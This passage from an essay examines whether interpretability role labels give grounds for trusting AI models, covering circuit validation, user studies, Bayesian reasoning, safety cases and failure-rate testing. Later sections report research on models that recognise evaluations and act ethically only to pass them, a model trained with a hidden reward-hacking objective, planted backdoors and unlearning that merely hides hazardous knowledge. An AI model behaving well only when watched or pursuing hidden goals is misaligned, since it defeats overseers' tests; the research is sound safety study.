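Two hand-built circuits met all three requirements. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, one for continuing repeated text met the independence and minimality requirements, and one for completing Python documentation met only minimality. The other two, the name circuit in GPT-2 and a circuit for comparing years, met none. Wang and colleagues had judged the name circuit minimal using a fixed threshold of 1%, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect.

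On an easier test, however, the name circuit matched the full model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did. So it's an imperfect account of the mechanism, but clearly not a product of chance.

Shi and colleagues also found that when they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, ablating the whole model reduced performance on the name task less than ablating the circuit alone. A large drop in performance after ablation can therefore partly reflect the choice of replacement values.

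### Checking an explanation step by step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard. It requires an explanation to be a program with as many steps as the network, along with a way to translate the network's activations into the program's symbols and back. The program must also satisfy four axioms.

| | Do the internal results match? | Does the output stay the same if the program replaces this part of the network? |
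|---|---|---|
| All steps up to a given point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step alone | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Each axiom allows some error, and researchers estimate the error rate as the share of test inputs that violate the axiom. The top row matters because small errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each right on 95% of inputs and their errors are independent, all ten are right on only about 60%.

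Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They presented evidence that the model first reads the formula clause by clause and then tries out possible values for the variables. A label such as "inference head" can't be tested this way, because it doesn't specify what the head should output for a given input. More than one explanation can also pass the test. Both readings of the XOR circuit appear to satisfy all four axioms, since the replacements only insert values that suit the input.

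### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Many researchers doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

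This is a good reply as long as the competing explanations agree about whatever the user wants to do. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use either explanation. But the two predict different answers if a developer edits the network by forcing the first neuron to its lowest level while neither input is on. The answer should be "no" if that neuron is the "not both" detector and "yes" if it's the "neither" detector.

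Researchers can also run an experiment where the predictions disagree, since at most one of them can be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions because each new test can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. If several remain, it recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

A pragmatist also needs null models. If adjusting the "calculation" heads raises a model's mathematics score, the label appears useful, but the developer should also try adjusting the same number of randomly chosen heads. If that raises the score just as much, the label did not contribute to the improvement.

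## Whether role labels give grounds for trust

A role label can pass every check described so far and still give a user no better reason to rely on the system. The claim that labels make people more confident, which psychologists can test by experiment, is easy to confuse with the claim that labels make confidence more justified. The second claim depends on whether labels are evidence that the system will satisfy its contract.

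### Seeing inside a model and catching its mistakes

Many people expect that users who can see how a model works will know when to overrule it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments where 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

The model was a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. In the first three experiments, the model used two features for some people and eight for others. Within each experiment, everyone priced the same apartments, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that both versions gave the same prediction. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the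 model.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. (Both groups would have done better, on average, to copy the model.)

One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model took no account of this odd combination and set the price far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

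| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Did visible workings make people correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (original version) | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

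The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the effect.

The regression amounts described the model completely and exactly, which no role label does, so a poor explanation can't have caused the problem. The study also gives only weak support to the idea that transparency makes people more confident. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's workings rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box did. In the second experiment, the difference was not significant.

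Seeing the model's workings helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who were experts looking for a failure, but hindered members of the public who were trying to price an apartment. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much each bathroom added to the model's predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

### Explanations that persuade

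Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's advice. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

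Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the tasks.

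On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in the average. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. If, for example, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 and lowered it by 10 points on the 8, they would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8. Their overall score would barely change, but they would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes, even though catching them is the main reason to have a person check its work.

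Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

The best explanations were written by hand and argued for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People who saw them did not answer significantly more accurately than people who saw only the AI's confidence, but more of them called the AI's help useful (63% compared with 45% on the logic questions, and 70% compared with 57% on the beer reviews).

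Research on neuroscience explanations offers a closer parallel to role labels. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, some good and some that only restated the finding. One such finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Half of the explanations also said that brain scans traced the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which explains nothing further. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), this addition made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts.

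Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that confirmed a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. Their classroom results showed the opposite effect. Among 887 students who rated an explanation of the finding about shared knowledge, adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good version from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

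One can easily write the equivalent sentence about a language model: "The model got this wrong because its inference heads were disrupted." This gives a location and a familiar name, but a reader who already knew that the model had reasoned badly learns very little from it. Väth and colleagues also cite evidence that people generally prefer explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, so the appeal may not be limited to explanations about the brain. Pictures may be less persuasive than words. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive, which is some reassurance that attention maps may not be either.

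*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) presents a theoretical model that suggests why familiar names could be so effective. In the model, explaining is a search for a concept that both sides already share. If the explainer has 1,000 concepts and the listener shares 9 of them, the search takes an average of 1,000/(9 + 1), or 100, attempts, and the two may sensibly give up and fall back on trust. A label such as "retrieval" or "truthfulness" seems to end the search at once because everybody knows the word, even though the listener's idea of truthfulness may have little to do with what the head computes.

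None of these experiments used role labels for attention heads or neurons, so applying their results to such labels is an extrapolation. They do show that people can find an explanation satisfying or useful without making better decisions because of it. So even if users said in a survey that they trusted a labelled model more, that would not show that the labels had helped them.

### When a finding is evidence of safety

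A finding raises the probability that a system is safe only if the finding is more likely in safe systems than in unsafe ones. Here "safe" means that the system will keep a stated contract. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(safe | finding) = P(finding | safe) × P(safe) / [P(finding | safe) × P(safe) + P(finding | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Suppose a developer starts out 80% sure that a model is safe. The model then passes a test that 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models would pass. The new probability is

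0.95 × 0.80 / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 0.93

The table applies the same calculation to other findings, always starting from 0.80. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Finding | How often safe models give it | How often unsafe models give it | Probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sort the heads into named roles | 60% | 60% | 0.80 |
| The model passes the test | 95% | 30% | 0.93 |
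| The model fails the test | 5% | 70% | 0.22 |
| A search finds a mechanism for harmful behaviour | 1% | 25% | 0.14 |
| The same search finds nothing | 99% | 75% | 0.84 |

In the first row, the probability stays at 0.80 because the two rates are equal. It would also stay there if the rates were both 5% or both 99%, so how hard the taxonomy was to produce doesn't matter. The probability stays the same even if all the labels are correct, since they would be correct about safe and unsafe models alike.

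It is reasonable to assume equal rates for most of the schemes so far. A model needs retrieval heads as much to assemble instructions for a weapon from documents in its prompt as to summarise a medical record. Nam and colleagues scored heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant and found nearly the same mix in all four of their models.

Some taxonomies do distinguish between models in other ways. Han and colleagues found four groups of neurons in large models, but not all four in GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. Finding all four in a model would be some evidence that it can reason. If the model's contract requires only reasoning, the labels give some grounds for trusting it, although a reasoning test would be simpler. If the contract requires the model to refuse dangerous requests, the ability to reason could make a breach more harmful.

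A taxonomy would be more informative about safety if it differed between models with a particular fault and models without it. The cognitive map by Sun and colleagues is a step toward this because it linked hallucination and sycophancy to distinct disruptions among groups of features. To use such a link as evidence, a developer would need to know how often the disruption appears in models with the fault and in models without it. Researchers can estimate both rates by planting faults in some copies of a model and leaving others unchanged.

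The developer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a model passes an arithmetic test, and researchers then find working "calculation heads". Any model that passed the test probably has something they could label this way, so the discovery adds almost nothing to the 0.93.

### Labels that locate a fault

The last two rows of the table show how a label can matter. Finding a harmful mechanism lowers the probability that the model is safe from 0.80 to 0.14. A search that finds nothing raises it only to 0.84, because the hypothetical method misses three-quarters of unsafe models.

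Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes an image classifier with a fault that an explanation can expose. It had learned to recognise chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, which often appeared with the sauce in its training photographs. An accuracy test on similar photographs would not distinguish it from a classifier that had learned what sauce looks like, but an analysis of which parts of the image it relied on would. The analysis also predicts that the classifier will label a spoon without sauce "chocolate sauce" and miss sauce that has no spoon beside it, and a developer could check both predictions in an afternoon.

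Bahador's "text detector" could become useful in the same way if erasing the axis labels turned out to change the model's predictions.

Role labels are most useful when a fault is already known or suspected. A developer who sees a model misread dates can look for the components responsible, repair them and predict which other dates the model should now read correctly. If the predictions hold, the developer has reason to think the repair fixed the cause and not just the examples that prompted it. A developer can't make such predictions from a general list of the model's roles, because the list doesn't address any particular kind of failure.

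Shen argues that it is much harder to show in this way that a model will do well than that it will fail. Even dozens of findings that a model learned sensible things would not establish that it will behave sensibly on the inputs that matter. A model succeeds only if every relevant part works, so one bad mechanism can be enough to make it fail.

### Trusting a system without looking inside

Shen argues more broadly that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. Shen treats an AI model as a function from inputs to outputs, and a contract as a set of measurable tasks on a stated range of inputs. Anyone who can run the model at will can measure how well it does those tasks, so they don't need to look inside it.

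Shen argues that inspection is also insufficient once models and contracts become complicated. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one however carefully they have read it. Similarly, medicine requires trials of a new drug even when there is a convincing theory of how it works. Shen accepts that inspection can be enough for a simple model with a simple contract.

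The argument that interpretability is unnecessary works in principle, but it depends on what "at will" means. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, so permission to try any prompt is very different from knowing what the model does on all of them. A model that misbehaves only after one particular phrase could pass any realistic number of tests. Shen concedes that evaluation can take enormous effort, and that looking inside the model can reveal limitations with little or no data, even before anyone has defined the contract precisely. So in practice, Shen's position still allows interpretability a substantial role in finding faults.

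Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Under "computational reliabilism", a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. The reasons for thinking it reliable come from outside the algorithm. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, first developed the idea for computer simulations and named four sources of such reasons: checking and validating the program, testing how robust its results are, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

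A record of accurate outputs isn't enough by itself to justify trust. Durán gives the example of a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. As a null model, they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, so the method alone did not produce the original score.

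Durán argues that the network still gives no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about these. Its internals might show that it measures the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. Even a perfectly accurate "mouth curvature" label would only describe how the network reached an output that nobody should believe.

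Durán looks for three kinds of support for trusting a system: good technical performance, a sound connection to scientific knowledge of the subject, and scrutiny by other researchers. On this view, role labels support trust only to the extent that they help people build, test or correct a reliable system.

Durán acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that a system can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to local doctors' judgement. Its American record was a poor guide to its performance in those countries, and no one could have learned this from that record alone.

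### What a mechanism adds to a track record

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation reply that a system's record supports predictions about cases like those in the record, while knowing how the system works also supports predictions about cases nobody has tried. Rabiza (2026) defends a version of this view in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Biologists explain an organism's behaviour by identifying its parts, what each part does and how the parts work together, and Rabiza argues that the same strategy improves our ability to predict and control neural networks.

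The name circuit in GPT-2 provides some support for basing trust on role labels, though it was more reliable for finding inputs likely to cause errors than for predicting what the model would do with them. Wang and colleagues used it to predict, correctly, that repeating both names would cause more errors, but it did not explain how the model still got most of those sentences right.

The reply also requires more than most taxonomies provide. Rabiza describes two main steps in discovering a mechanism: breaking the system into parts and operations (decomposition) and matching the operations to the parts (localisation). Researchers may then put the pieces back together in a working model (recomposition). In one project on an image classifier, researchers at OpenAI aimed to learn how a group of neurons detects curves and then rebuild the procedure from scratch in a new network. The explanation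 passes a demanding test if the rebuilt version detects curves.

A functional taxonomy lists parts and their roles but usually leaves out how the parts are connected. A bicycle parts list can correctly identify the lever as the part that operates the brake and the pads as the parts that grip the wheel, even if the cable between them is detached. A rider therefore can't tell from the list whether the bicycle will stop.

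### The CAST trial

Doctors have long chosen treatments by reasoning from mechanisms, and some of those choices were badly wrong. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this reasoning.

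According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), the main comparison included 1,498 patients who had recently had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors gave 755 of them either encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. The trial stopped early, after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm.

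The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the mechanism predicted, but they also caused fatal rhythm disturbances, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report that includes a history of flecainide. A second trial, of a third drug, ended in 1992 for similar reasons. In the terms of *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*, the count of extra beats was a surrogate, and death was the hard endpoint that patients cared about.

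Intervening on a labelled component can also damage abilities other than the one targeted. In a task with plural nouns, the gates that Nam and colleagues fitted stopped a model from learning the task from examples, as intended, but also badly damaged its ability to follow written instructions. Anyone who measured only the targeted ability would have judged the intervention a success.

The CAST trial is less damaging to mechanistic reasoning than it first appears. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. A fuller account of the drug's effects would have given doctors a reason to doubt the simple one, which was more incomplete than wrong. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes CAST as the standard example of why statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence, then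 presents an objection by the philosopher Holman. He argues that the main problem was the influence of drug companies, and that the case doesn't provide enough grounds for ranking one kind of evidence above the other.

CAST studied only people who had had a heart attack, but doctors later extended its warning about flecainide to several other heart conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation. The episode further supports the mechanist, because it shows that outcome data, like a mechanism, can mislead people who apply it to cases it doesn't cover. Deciding which patients are similar enough requires some idea of how the drug works.

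A developer can use a mechanism to predict which new situations are likely to differ from the tested ones. That prediction then needs its own test, which has to measure the outcome named in the contract. If the contract is that a model won't help anyone write malware, the developer should count how often the model helps produce working malware, not just check that a "refusal head" is active.

### The dispute over interpretability as a safety tool

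In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability. He was optimistic that researchers could build an "MRI for AI", a way of scanning a model's internals, within five to ten years. The following month Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field had produced almost nothing of lasting use and should get fewer resources.

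The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. One argument is that if such a short description captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. This is a good reason to doubt that a complete explanation is possible, but a safety finding can be useful without being complete. For example, knowing that an image classifier "looks for the spoon" is enough to predict a failure.

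Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. Short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. One example is the disguised malware request that researchers at Anthropic could not trace.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list interpretability methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. The apparent meaning of the BERT neurons changed with the dataset, and image explanations barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. This result is especially relevant because it compares interpretability with an alternative on a task that matters for safety. But Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far when they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Researchers have used these methods to trace part of a hidden goal and to change the behaviour it produced,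 although some of that behaviour survived.

The two sides are closer than the reply's title suggests, because Hendrycks and Hiscott don't propose to rely on behaviour alone. They favour representation engineering, which involves looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusting them, for example to make a model more honest. They suggest that Amodei's comparison suits their approach better, because a real MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

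Under the likelihood test, producing a readable picture of a model does not by itself count in favour of either approach. Developers could compare the two by giving both teams a set of models, some with planted faults, without saying which ones are faulty. The share of faulty models that each team flags and the share of sound models that it flags by mistake are the two rates used in Bayes' rule. The comparison should also include a simple behavioural test, since it would be hard to justify an expensive scan that finds fewer faults than a list of well-chosen questions.

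## What further evidence deployment would need

A developer who releases a system has to commit to a use, a set of users and an acceptably low rate of harm. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers justify such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A role label can be one of several pieces of evidence in a safety case, and even a small case makes it fairly easy to see what other evidence is missing.

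### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts by stating who will use the system, for what, and with which safeguards. The claim sets a limit on a particular harm in that use, much like the contract in Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust. The evidence might be test results, a proof or a record of past use. The argument gives reasons to expect this evidence if the claim is true and not if it is false. A critic should be able to point to one step of the argument and say what it lacks.

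Anthropic's current models show why the stated use matters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A taxonomy of heads or neurons would give both the same labels, but a safety case for one wouldn't cover the other, because the users and the safeguards differ.

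Developers can easily leave the argument implicit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the models' system card (the developer's report on its tests of them), Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on biological threats but asks what higher score would have changed it. A safety case would have to answer that question before anyone ran the tests.

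### A small case with its gaps

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell patients and their family doctors which drugs to continue and at what dose. The claim is that, for this hospital's English-language records, at most one summary in 10,000 gives a wrong dose. Researchers have labelled a set of "retrieval heads" in the model. Masking them ruins the model's ability to find facts in a document, while masking the same number of random heads does little damage.

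A case that rests on the label might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from the label | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes each dose from the record, through its retrieval heads | Masking the heads ruins retrieval on a benchmark | The model may sometimes fill in the usual dose of a drug from memory |
| The heads pick out the right dose | They attend to the answer in benchmark documents | A record can list an old dose and a new one, but each benchmark document has one answer |
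| Later components pass the dose on unchanged | None | Nobody has labelled the feed-forward layers |
| Wrong doses appear in at most 1 summary in 10,000 | None | The label comes with no error rate |

In the first two rows, the label gives the hospital a reason to test records with an unusual prescribed dose and records in which a dose has changed. Someone with clinical experience would probably have thought of both tests without knowing about the heads, but there is no harm in having another reason to run them.

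The last row is the serious problem, because no amount of further work on the label "retrieval" would produce an error rate. The hospital could find every retrieval head, show that each one copies text, and still not know whether the model gets one dose in 100 wrong or one in a million.

### Thirty thousand clean summaries

The obvious way to get a number is to have the model write summaries for n records and ask pharmacists to check every dose. Suppose they find no errors. If the true failure rate is p, and the records are independent draws from those the model will meet in use, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

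(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0  
p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To support the hospital's claim, the pharmacists would have to check about 30,000 summaries without finding a wrong dose. If they found one, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and they would have to check about 47,000 summaries in total without finding a second.

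The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would produce a run this long without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is different from the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before the test.

A hospital's model could pass this test and still give a wrong dose once in 10,000 summaries. Over 10 million summaries, that is 1,000 wrong doses. Whether this is acceptable depends on the stated use, for example whether a pharmacist reads each summary before it goes out and how often doctors make the same mistake. For a system that might help somebody build a weapon, 1,000 failures would be far too many.

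In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained how quickly testing becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Designers of critical aircraft software may have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

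Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that a good record predicts less than people tend to assume. Suppose that, before any testing, someone considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n successes in a row, the probability of m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is very close to one half. So after 30,000 summaries without an error, a hospital with no other evidence should expect about an even chance of an error in the next 30,000. Other evidence can improve these odds, and knowledge of how the model works might provide it. But getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion would require that knowledge to supply nearly all the evidence.

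### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three depends on testing the model with the inputs it will meet in use. Suppose 1% of the hospital's real records include scanned handwriting and the test set has none. The tests then limit the failure rate only on the other 99%, and the overall rate could be as high as

0.99 × 3/n + 0.01 × 1

This never falls below 1%, however large n becomes. The hospital can fix the problem by drawing test records at random from its own files, as long as next year's files resemble this year's. A developer whose model will answer any question from any user has no such set of records to sample.

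A model that can tell when it is being tested weakens the bound in another way. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well on all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the remaining tests carry any information, so the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / [(1 − r) × n]

If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests as tests, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no bound on the failure rate.

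*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being evaluated. This partly suppressed that awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

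The gap is too large for chance to explain. A model that misbehaves 8% of the time would pass 100 independent tests in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts. Yet a developer who saw 100 clean results and applied the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the misbehavior rate at 3%.

The 8% isn't a clean measurement either. The vector only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because subtracting a direction can itself disturb a model in ways that cause bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call telling the two apart a core difficulty. A sensible check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether the model misbehaves just as often.

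Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often on a test than the model it replaces, but its output more often mentions that it is being tested. A developer can't credit the whole improvement to better behaviour based on that test alone.

### Predictions written down in advance

A role label is much more useful to a safety case when it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Nanda and colleagues recommend such predictions as a general test of understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives a user, they should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. If they think a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

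In the hospital case, suppose the researchers notice that the retrieval heads favour whichever dose comes last in a record. They should then expect wrong doses in records that put the current prescription before the patient's history. Before running the model, they would write down their prediction for each of 20 record layouts that they had not used to study the heads.

The researchers would also need to compare their predictions on the 20 cases with those of a colleague who has read a few hundred of the model's summaries but knows nothing about its heads. If the researchers get 18 right and the colleague gets 17, knowing about the heads has added almost nothing. The prediction that Wang and colleagues drew from the GPT-2 name circuit was never tested against this kind of baseline.

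Testing predictions of this kind has already changed some researchers' minds. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't. The team had also been improving the autoencoders' reconstruction scores, but couldn't say what a given score meant for any practical purpose. They doubt they could have reached a confident conclusion about the method from those scores.

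An accurate label can also be the wrong basis for a prediction. Many labels describe what makes a component or feature active, but a developer who plans to edit the model needs to know what effect that activity has. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

A perfect score on the 20 layouts would support the claim in the table's second row about which dose the heads pick out, and it would show the pharmacists which records to check most carefully. It still wouldn't provide the error rate the hospital is missing.

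### Looking for faults that someone planted

The likelihood test requires knowing an inspection's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective: to exploit the known biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes and extra verses to poems. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

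This is some of the best evidence that access to a model's internals and training can help people find a serious fault. It is harder to say how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Marks and colleagues also planted the objective partly by training the model on documents about reward-model biases, which left unusually good clues. A fault that arises by accident may leave no such documents.

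The sample is also small. If a method succeeds with probability q each time and the teams work independently, three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any q of at least 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't measure how often the same methods would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

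Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closer to testing component labels in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They studied open-weight models, in which anyone can inspect every neuron, and chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. For models with planted faults, such as a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears, they compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

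They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the lower scores on a knowledge test could have claimed in a safety case that the model no longer had this knowledge. The evidence from the neurons is a reason to remove that claim.

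An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a fault. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." That is right when the method's detection rate is unknown. If testers have measured the rate by planting faults, a clean result gives a developer some information, although the measured rate covers only the kinds of fault they planted.

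### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried, which sampling can't do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each transformer had one layer, with attention but no feed-forward sublayer, and its only task was to output the largest number in a short list. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models.

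The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can run them all. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸, which is too many. An explanation of how the model works can make the proof shorter. If the attention mechanism favours larger numbers and copies what it attends to, we can check how strongly it prefers the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then use those results to prove a claim about whole lists.

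*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program, called a verifier, that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The bound holds even if the explanation is poor, but a poor explanation makes the bound weak or the proof very long. A bad role label, by contrast, can leave a reader just as confident as a good one. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the bound can also be used to grade the explanation.

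A short proof has to assume the worst case for everything it leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which can shift the model's score for the right answer by up to 0.01. If they vary independently and tend to cancel, their total will usually be around 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 pushing the same way, which gives 1.0 and may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers compounding structureless errors and identify them as a key obstacle. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would make the method more practical but lose much of what makes a proof attractive for safety.

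They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The hospital would need an extremely tight bound. If a model writes the right dose in 99.99% of summaries but the proof guarantees only 95%, the proof is correct but too weak to support the claim. The hospital would also have to define mathematically what its records look like and what counts as a wrong dose, which is much harder than specifying "the largest of these numbers."

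### Watching the system in use

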